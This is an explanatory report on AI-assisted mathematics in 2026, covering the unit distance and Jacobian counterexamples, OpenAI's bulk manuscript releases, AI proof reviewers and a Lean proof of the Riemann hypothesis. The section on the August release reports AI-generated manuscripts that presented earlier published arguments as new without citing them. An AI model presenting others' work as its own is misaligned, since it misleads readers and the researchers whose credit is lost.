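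This calculation assumes that numbers factor in only one way, which is false in most of the larger systems, where some combinations of factors correspond to no actual number. The proof therefore sorts the combinations into classes, chosen so that dividing one member of a class by another always gives an actual number. It then needs only one class with many members, and such a class must exist if the combinations far outnumber the classes. This requires systems of higher and higher degree in which the classes stay comparatively few and the chosen primes still split. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s shows that such systems exist.

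### How nine mathematicians checked it

*An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) reports that, at OpenAI, Lijie Chen ran the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. They then asked outside mathematicians to check it, including Daniel Litt, who knew the Golod–Shafarevich theory and was quickly convinced.

Nine of the outsiders published a shorter proof alongside their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model's construction made many primes split at once. Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if the construction uses high powers of its factors, and the published example uses the prime 101. Victor Wang suggested a simpler type of number system. The resulting proof takes a few pages, assuming a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Wang thought the short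 length had helped, because people might have been less willing to check a longer argument in detail.

A formal check takes far more work. The full Lean version has 1.2 million lines. The system in *Beyond the Library* needed only 14,831 lines, and another system, Aleph Prover, needed about 33,000, but both assumed two theorems from the literature without proving them.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals, "without any hesitation", and thought no earlier AI proof came close to that standard. Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. He had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using number systems whose degree stayed bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Sawin explains that the idea looked unpromising because,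 for any fixed degree, the natural generalisation of the grid gives the same bound as Erdős's, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a higher degree to help.

Other number theorists had already used similar sorting arguments and built suitable sequences of number systems for other purposes. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the model's paper did not cite this work properly. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample about as quickly if somebody had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to.

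### Better exponents and the sum-product conjecture

OpenAI's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version gives about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, so small that n would need about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits for n<sup>δ</sup> to reach 2. Sawin sharpened each step and obtained δ = 0.014 before the end of May.

Sawin's formula depends on a finite choice of primes and a few other parameters, so a computer can search for better values. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) treats this search as an optimization problem, much like those given to AlphaEvolve. People on MathOverflow were already working on the problem. The public table *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists a value of 0.0347 from about 24 May, though it marks this and several other entries as unverified. By 4 July, the best value was 0.0358, according to Tao. The upper limit is still 1/3.

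According to Liu, Anthropic reported days after OpenAI's announcement that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Tao describes a version that uses only the square roots of ordinary primes and gives n<sup>1 + c/log log log n</sup> pairs. This refutes Erdős's sharper conjecture that the grid is essentially optimal, but is consistent with an upper bound of n<sup>1 + o(1)</sup>.

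Mathematicians soon applied related techniques to sums and products. Adding any two members of the set {1, 2, 3, 4}, or a member to itself, gives 7 different sums, and multiplying them in the same way gives 9 different products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that a large set of k numbers always has nearly k² different sums or nearly k² different products. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture requires. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, as Quanta Magazine notes.

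### What the Jacobian conjecture claims

A polynomial map in three variables sends each point (x, y, z) to a point whose three coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its partial derivatives measure how fast each output changes with each input, and the determinant of the 3×3 table they form is called the Jacobian determinant. The absolute value of this determinant at a point is the factor by which the map scales a tiny volume around that point. Wherever the determinant is not 0, the map sends nearby points to different places.

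For example, the two-variable map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has the table

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x + y² | 1 | 2y |
| y | 0 | 1 |

and its determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point. The map also has an inverse made of polynomials, (u, v) → (u − v², v). The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that every polynomial map whose determinant is a constant other than 0 has such an inverse. With one variable this is easy, because a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line.

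A map with an inverse cannot send two different points to the same place. A polynomial map is therefore a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and two different points have the same image.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one on X with the words "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", which Monash Lens used as a headline. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable 5 with work that led to the map. With s standing for 1 + xy, its three coordinates are

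f₁ = s³z + y²s(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3xs²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The highest-degree term is x³y³z, so the map has degree 7.

### Checking the map by hand

The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) have the same image. At the first, s = 1 and most terms vanish, leaving (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second, s and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so

f₁ = −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

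f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), has the same image, because changing the signs of both x and y leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are both 0 here.

The determinant takes more work to calculate, but a symmetry shortens the calculation. Multiplying x by k, dividing y by k and dividing z by k² divides f₁ by k², divides f₂ by k and multiplies f₃ by k. This divides volumes by k² in both the input and output spaces, so the determinant is unchanged. Choosing k = 1/x moves any point with x ≠ 0 to one with x = 1, so it is enough to calculate the determinant at x = 1.

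Adding a multiple of one row to another does not change a determinant, and the same is true of columns. At x = 1, add s³ times the third row of the table of derivatives to the first row and 3s² times the third row to the second. Then add the second column to the first. With q short for 6sz + 18s² − 30s + 4, the table becomes

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −s | 1 + sq/2 | 0 |
| −2 | q | 0 |
| −1 − 6y − 3z | −3 | −1 |

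Its determinant is

−1 × (−sq + 2 + sq) = −2.

The terms containing q cancel, so the determinant is −2 for every y and z when x ≠ 0. Because the determinant is a polynomial, it must also equal −2 at x = 0. It is therefore constant, and the conjecture is false.

A computer algebra system can do all this from a few lines of code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) formally verified the map almost immediately. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated 20 July and uses Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Lean versions appeared the same day. The entry also proves that the conjecture fails in every higher dimension, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

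The two-dimensional case is still open. According to Liu, it is also the case that experts mostly care about.

### Why the map works

The quick check did not show where the map came from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao argues that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it, using a count similar to this one. The Jacobian determinant of a degree-7 map in three variables can have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree has up to 1,330 coefficients. All of them except the constant term must be 0, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust.

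Tao's post, written two days after the announcement, explains the map in terms of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore have the same product, just as three points have the same image under Alpöge's map. If the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, one can still tell which root of the cubic belongs to the linear polynomial after a small change, so nearby pairs have different products.

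These pairs of polynomials have five coefficients, so two conditions reduce them to three dimensions. Surprisingly, for the right conditions, a polynomial change of variables turns the set of remaining pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Other mathematicians extended the result just as quickly. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. Gao, with help from Claude, then built maps in higher dimensions that are not just Alpöge's map with extra variables added.

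It is less clear how much of the discovery was Claude's. Adamczewski and Bloom pointed out in September that the prompts behind this and similar results had not been published, so expert users may have steered the search.

### A Hadamard matrix of order 668

In August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, again with Claude's help, found another object that is easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. One of order 4 is

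```
+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +
```

Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. Since the construction of order 428 in 2005, the smallest unresolved order had been 668. A month before the announcement, *Multiplier obstructions for Legendre pairs of length 333* (2026) had ruled out many symmetrical versions of one promising construction, but did not settle whether a matrix of order 668 exists.

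On 12 August Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced matrices for all twelve missing orders below 2,000, including 668. A program can check the matrix of order 668 in a moment by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows in 668 places each, or about 149 million comparisons. Finding it by trying every possibility is infeasible, because there are about 10<sup>134,000</sup> ways to fill the matrix.

Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) verified all twelve and analysed their structure in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*. In the process, they constructed matrices for sixteen orders that were open in the published literature. They list 95 orders up to 10,000 that still have no known matrix.

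Unlike the Jacobian map, the new matrices support a conjecture, but they settle only twelve cases of it. If no matrix of order 668 existed, no comparably short calculation could have proved that.

### Are refutations easier for AI than proofs?

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof, which "came as a big relief". He thought a proof would have required a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

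After seeing the solution, Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. Although that only settles whether to prove or disprove the conjecture, it would have helped a great deal because most experts believed the conjecture was true. Gowers had thought about the problem and never tried to disprove it. He guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's proof for a related distance problem would need a much longer one.

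This suggests that AI's advantage came partly from working on what people had neglected. Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into proving the conjecture, since Erdős always believed it. A model can spend time on the side that looks unlikely. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that most of it was devoted to building a counterexample.

Across AI-assisted mathematics more broadly, papers have reported more proofs than refutations. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a survey by Jin, Ke and Sui of papers from March to August 2026, found 717 records of named open problems in papers where AI had made a mathematical contribution. The papers reported 329 conjectures proved and 181 refuted. Another 93 were partly resolved, 103 were still open and 11 were unclear. All these counts are based on the papers' own claims.

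Proofs made up 65% of the 510 reported resolutions, but this does not mean that they are easier than disproofs. Mathematicians usually conjecture what they have reason to believe, so most conjectures may well be true. If 80% of the conjectures people tried with AI were true, AI would have settled the false ones at more than twice the rate of the true ones. If 65% were true, the rates would be equal. Nobody knows the actual share, and failed attempts seldom lead to papers.

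The counts also don't show how many results were easy to check. A single object, like the matrix of order 668, can prove that something exists, while a refutation can require a long argument, as it did for the unit distance problem. AI has also proved hard conjectures, including the one in problem 1196. In May, Gowers expected more solutions to problems that would be difficult to dismiss as easier than they had looked. In November, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

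Mathematicians may learn less from a refutation than they would have from a proof. Bloom thinks a proof of the unit distance conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample provides none. But it showed that number theory can contribute more to such problems than mathematicians had suspected, and Bloom's work on sums and products was one of the first results to follow.

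## OpenAI's bulk releases of results in August and October 2026

Mathematicians confirmed the Jacobian counterexample within a day because it was a single short formula. OpenAI's next releases gave them far more to check. On 1 August 2026 the company published ten results in a 249-page document, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts. Most of the results are general proofs, which someone has to read in full unless they come with a Lean proof.

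### The ten August results

An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the August results while the company was testing it on open research problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists them:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper limits on how densely equal spheres can fill a space of many dimensions |
| Codes | Exponentially better bounds on how many strings of 0s and 1s can all differ from one another in a given number of places |
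| Group theory | Existence of a group that is not "sofic" |
| Operator algebras | Disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, that certain groups can be recovered from their von Neumann algebras |
| Arithmetic circuits | New lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum games | Proof that winning many parallel rounds of a two-player quantum game becomes exponentially unlikely |
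| Lattices | Proof that even a rough answer to the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, is hard to compute |
| Convex bodies | The largest volume in Ehrhart's conjecture, in every dimension |
| Ramsey theory | A much higher lower bound for networks with many colours (Erdős problem 183) |
| Extremal graph theory | Results on two conjectures about networks that avoid a given pattern (Erdős problems 146 and 180) |

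Ehrhart conjectured that if a convex shape in n dimensions has its centre of gravity at the origin, and no other point with whole-number coordinates lies inside it, then its largest possible volume is (n + 1)ⁿ/n!. In the plane, the largest possible area is 4.5, which is the area of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

The Ramsey result concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a link in one of k colours. With two colours, a set can have at most five points without containing a triangle of a single colour, and with three colours it can have at most 16. Problem 183 concerns how fast this maximum grows with k. The new bound shows that, for any fixed number c, the maximum exceeds c^k once k is large enough.

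OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its list prices, or $200 per solution. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it translated all ten arguments into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the $2,000 excludes the cost of training the model and the surrounding human work. The figure also covers only the successful attempts. Willison (2026), a software developer who took the $2,000 to be the price of each result, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many failed attempts it had paid for. If the model had also failed on 90 problems at $200 each, the cost would have been $2,000 per result.

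### The dispute over credit

The Lean proofs meant nobody had to search the 249 pages for a fatal mistake, but Lean does not record where an idea came from. In its original announcement, OpenAI said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that within days specialists had traced two of the most exciting results to recent papers.

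Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected to the sphere packing result. Its proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but the manuscript presented it as new. Miller accused OpenAI of ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and called this research misconduct.

The other complaint concerned the group that is not sofic. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, was stunned by the result until he and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, still called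 the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the manuscript, and blamed the company's publicity for the claim of no progress. Miller's charge is more serious because it concerns the manuscript itself. An identical argument in an earlier paper is good evidence that a citation is missing but weak evidence that somebody omitted it deliberately, because a model can reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone noticing, as GPT-5 seems to have done with Noga Alon's.

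Liu mentions that some researchers also suspect key ideas came from their unpublished work. Outsiders would find this much harder to confirm, and the evidence Howlett reports consists entirely of published papers.

OpenAI reworded its announcement to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing problem. The company takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. It also argues that naming human authors for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. That argument defends OpenAI's authorship policy but doesn't address Miller's complaint about a missing citation, since an AI-generated paper can cite earlier work as easily as any other.

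### The October release

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October came from the unreleased model that had produced its Navier–Stokes proof the month before. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of results. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

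The release covers subjects from abstract algebra to quantum algorithms, and some of the problems were more than a century old. One of the best-known results concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment in every direction. According to Liu, the manuscript shows that such sets in four-dimensional space have full dimension, even though their volume can be zero.

The 372 families are 9% of the 4,000 problems attempted, but not all of them are complete solutions. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the families as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

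Leech and colleagues also very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. The upper figure per result is close to GPT-6 Astra's cost per solution on FrontierMath Erdős, counting failures.

Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. The rest are general proofs, and some of them are formalized in Lean. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives OpenAI's count of 300 main results formalized out of 719 manuscripts (42%). The other 419 manuscripts have only a prose proof. In its notes on the release, OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

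### A sign error in three papers

The total was 719 because OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts by then. On 7 October, less than a day after the release, the company announced that it had found a sign error in one of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. One of the three concerned the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, in the special case of Weil classes on abelian varieties of dimension eight.

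A wrong sign can invalidate an entire proof. For example, suppose a construction works only if a certain quantity is not 0, and the calculation gives a + a = 2a. If the plus sign should have been a minus, the true value is a − a = 0, and the construction fails. Any later paper that uses the constructed object also fails, however careful its own argument is.

The faulty argument had almost certainly not been checked in Lean, since the kernel would have rejected the step that relied on the wrong sign. Formalizing the first paper would therefore probably have kept the error out of all three published papers.

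By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level. OSVerify, an AI reviewer, later checked eleven prominent manuscripts and found a nontrivial mistake in every one, though the main conclusions of all eleven survived revision.

| Check or correction | Manuscripts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 300 of 719 | Main result formalized |
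| OpenAI's withdrawals, 7 October | 3 | Withdrawn for the sign error |
| OpenAI's revisions, by 10 October | 14 | Repaired |
| OSVerify, reported in November | 11 | Mistakes in all; main conclusions survived |

The eleven may include some of the 14 repaired earlier, so in total between 17 and 28 manuscripts have known mistakes. That is less than 4% of the release, but it is a poor estimate of the error rate because most of the manuscripts have not been checked as closely. OSVerify's result suggests that mistakes in the prose are common and usually repairable. However, its sample was small and consisted of papers on central problems, so it may not represent the rest.

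Neal McBurnett, who followed the release from outside mathematics, downloaded all its Lean proofs and checked that they were consistent. He writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that he did not understand any of them, so his check could not establish that the formal statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they did.

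### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Experts gave one result far more attention than the others. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and both concern the zeta function. For large s, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …,

and mathematicians extend it to complex values of s for which the sum does not converge. The values of s where the function equals 0 determine how evenly the primes are spread. The important ones have real parts between 0 and 1.

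A classical formula estimates how many primes there are up to x. Each zero with real part β contributes a wave to the error, and the wave's height grows roughly like x<sup>β</sup>. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, β is 1/2 for all of these zeros and the error is about the square root of x, so about half of the digits in the estimate are right. For x = 10<sup>10</sup>, the formula gives 455,055,615 and the true number is 455,052,511, so the first five of the nine digits agree.

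The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that every β stay below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, about a tenth of the digits would be correct however large x became. Earlier theorems allowed zeros whose real parts approached 1, so the share of digits they guaranteed approached 0 as x grew.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Lichtman called the proof AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version. Alex Kontorovich wrote on X that a person who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

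The proof contains no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need some. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It draws partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had developed, and both were among the number theorists who worked to understand it. By 19 October, 13 days after the release, experts had worked through the argument and were beginning to explore its implications.

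Few of the other manuscripts were likely to get the same treatment. The zeta-function manuscript had a famous theorem, readers who had invented some of its methods, and an unusually careful presentation. Constantin reports that a person edited it for readability, an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure. People therefore probably can't digest a result of this depth in much less than thirteen days.

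On 20 November, 45 days after the release, Levent Alpöge announced his and Claude's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which immediately implies the weaker theorem from October. The October argument remains useful because specialists can follow it and may be able to apply its methods elsewhere.

### AI reviewers

Several groups have tried to automate refereeing. An ordinary approach is to ask a language model whether a proof is correct, perhaps many times, and take a vote. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, describes a more elaborate method with two agents. The first divides the proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors. The second examines each suspected error separately and classifies it as nonexistent, minor or substantial. This division exploits a small generator–verifier gap, since a model that cannot find an error can often recognise it when shown where to look.

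One test of AI proof reviewers used 94 answers to First Proof problems, of which experts had judged 59 wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers could reject at most 5% of the correct answers, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every wrong proof by rejecting everything. All the reviewers ran on the same deliberately weak model, to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer.

| Method | Wrong proofs rejected |
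|---|---|
| One model, one review | 0% |
| Vote among 16 reviews | 36% |
| OSVerify | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 62% |

A single review scored 0% because it could meet the limit only by passing everything. OSVerify did better but still missed about 25 of the 59 wrong proofs. The trained version rejected 90% of the wrong answers to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

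If 10% of the 419 manuscripts without Lean proofs, or 42, are seriously wrong, and OSVerify performs as it did on the First Proof answers, it would reject about 24 of the wrong manuscripts and 19 of the 377 correct ones. Experts could start with those 43 manuscripts, more than half of which would be wrong. About 18 wrong manuscripts would remain among the 376 that passed, so a pass would raise the chance that a manuscript is correct from 90% to about 95%. A stronger model would presumably do better, but its error rates on new research are unknown.

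OSVerify's reviews of research papers have used stronger models. One review concerned an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, which states that two ways of building a basis give the same result. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed that error, ChatGPT and Codex found no mistakes in three more reviews, but OSVerify found a second error that made the proof invalid. An OSVerify review takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance, so it is practical to run on every manuscript. Experts still had to confirm the mistakes it found in OpenAI's eleven preprints.

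### The checking backlog

The Verge asked more than three dozen mathematicians about the October release, and their descriptions included "overwhelming" and "surreal". Its headline carried the prediction that they would need years to make sense of the material. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports fears that releases like this could overwhelm peer review and reduce the value of graduate study. OpenAI's advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion". A mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations doubted that the company had properly checked all the results.

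It is also unclear whom a referee should ask about a difficult step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the only author on the papers is "OpenAI". A spokesperson said a paper was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". David Holmes co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, in which thousands of mathematicians have called for credit and responsibility to stay with people. He points out that an author usually had the idea, wrote the text, would be embarrassed by a mistake, and can answer questions about the work. A language model cannot fill all of these roles.

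Nobody appears to have measured the hours that checking the release has taken, but First Proof allows a rough estimate. Its referees spent about 12 hours in total on each answer, for problems whose human proofs were at most eight pages long. OpenAI's August results averaged 25 pages. If the October manuscripts are similar, and refereeing time is proportional to length, each will take about 36 hours:

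419 manuscripts × 36 hours ≈ 15,100 hours.

At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about nine years of full-time work for one person. The 300 manuscripts with Lean proofs would need much less time, adding 600 hours if an expert takes two hours to compare each formal statement with the original problem. Halving the time per manuscript would reduce the total to about 8,000 hours, and doubling it would raise the total to about 31,000.

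The model used about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing to produce the 372 successful results, or about 12,000 hours including failures, if each failure took as long as a success. Computing hours are easy to buy, and many runs can happen at once. A thousand mathematicians could also provide 15,000 hours of checking by giving 15 hours each. But for many of the manuscripts, only a few specialists can judge the argument, and they have their own research to do. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on results from AI, which should help to pay for some of this work.

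### Arguments over early release

OpenAI published the manuscripts without waiting for people to verify or even understand them all. It was following the advice of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, which had issued guidelines on 29 September. Kevin Buzzard supported this decision, arguing that it wastes resources to keep working on a theorem that already has a proof (王, 2026, *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*).

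A month's delay could waste a lot of mathematicians' time. If one person were working full-time on each of the 372 problems, together they would put in 31 years of work during that month. If only one problem in ten had someone working on it full-time, the total would still be about three years. Some of that work would lead to other discoveries, so not all of it would be wasted. Secrecy would also have left OpenAI as the only group that knew which problems to avoid.

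Buzzard's argument is strongest for the results with Lean proofs. A specialist whose problem is among the 419 others may have no reason to continue, since the published proof could be correct, but cannot safely build on that proof until somebody has checked it. This concern is realistic, as three papers were withdrawn within the first day.

Some researchers complained that the release had scooped their own work. Alvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, asked why OpenAI had to publish the answers to hundreds of problems at once. Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, acknowledged that some people might, regrettably, have to abandon projects, but still considered the day a major moment in the history of mathematics.

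The advisory group had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, because of the risk of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI refused, saying in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. The group also wanted companies to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI gave an average computing figure for the whole release, but published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

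Many of these objections apply to producing hundreds of results in private, not to publishing them afterwards. OpenAI could have reduced the burden by first publishing the formalized results and a list of the other problems it believed it had solved, then releasing the remaining proofs as it checked them. Specialists would have had fewer doubtful manuscripts to read, but for each listed problem they would have had to decide whether to trust a proof they could not see.

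## The Riemann hypothesis and other very large computer-checked proofs

More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts had only a prose proof, which someone still has to read. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no paper. Lean users confirmed it within about a day. A week later, the most detailed attempt to explain it in ordinary mathematics still assumed the proof's central estimate.

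### What the hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the same zeta function as the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. At s = 2 its sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which comes to π²/6, or about 1.645. Euler discovered that the function is also a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2<sup>−s</sup>) × 1/(1 − 3<sup>−s</sup>) × 1/(1 − 5<sup>−s</sup>) × …

At s = 2, the first four factors are 4/3, 9/8, 25/24 and 49/48. Their product is about 1.595, and the factors for larger primes supply the rest. Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

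The zeta function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The first of these other zeros is near 1/2 + 14.13i. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all have real part exactly 1/2, which would keep the oscillations they add to the prime-counting error as small as possible. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over the count of primes.

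A single nontrivial zero off the critical line would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding one, but no number of such checks could prove the hypothesis.

### Alpöge's release

Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code that proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble the zeta function, but their coefficients follow a repeating pattern. One example is 1 − 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/5<sup>s</sup> − 1/7<sup>s</sup> + …, whose zeros govern how evenly the primes divide between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

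The library is larger than Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is not the largest Lean proof. In October the startup Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a known theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the formalization's size as 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days. Alpöge's proof, by contrast, was new, so there was no printed version to follow.

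Alpöge also joked in his note that a written version had reached more than 250,000 pages. According to Adrien's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026), news reports repeated the figure, and Alpöge later admitted it was a joke.

### Who did what

Almost everything known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge. He writes that he had Claude combine two quite different ideas that had already worked together in a simpler setting. He then guided it to the corresponding setting for the Riemann hypothesis, after which, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. A timeline that Claude compiled begins on 6 October, and Alpöge dates the breakthrough to the night of Sunday 15 November. He says he has little command of some of the mathematics Claude used, and that his descriptions of those parts paraphrase Claude's summary.

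The method descends from one Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes several times at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of "theta lifts", a standard way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links. Alpöge adds that he had recognised a weaker form of Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in results OpenAI had published.

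Quanta Magazine concluded that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. An earlier attempt is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked to, but had found another new result about the zeta function along the way. The November proof came from an internal model that may have been stronger, so Alpöge's guidance may not explain the difference. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, considers Alpöge perhaps better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), he says he cannot tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing.

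### The argument in outline

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps of a familiar kind.

1. Take a certain sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. The hard estimate is that a weighted combination of such differences, for the zeta function and its relatives, stays below x<sup>1/2 + 9ε</sup>, where ε can be as small as one likes. It holds throughout arbitrarily late windows from Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>, such as the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000,000.
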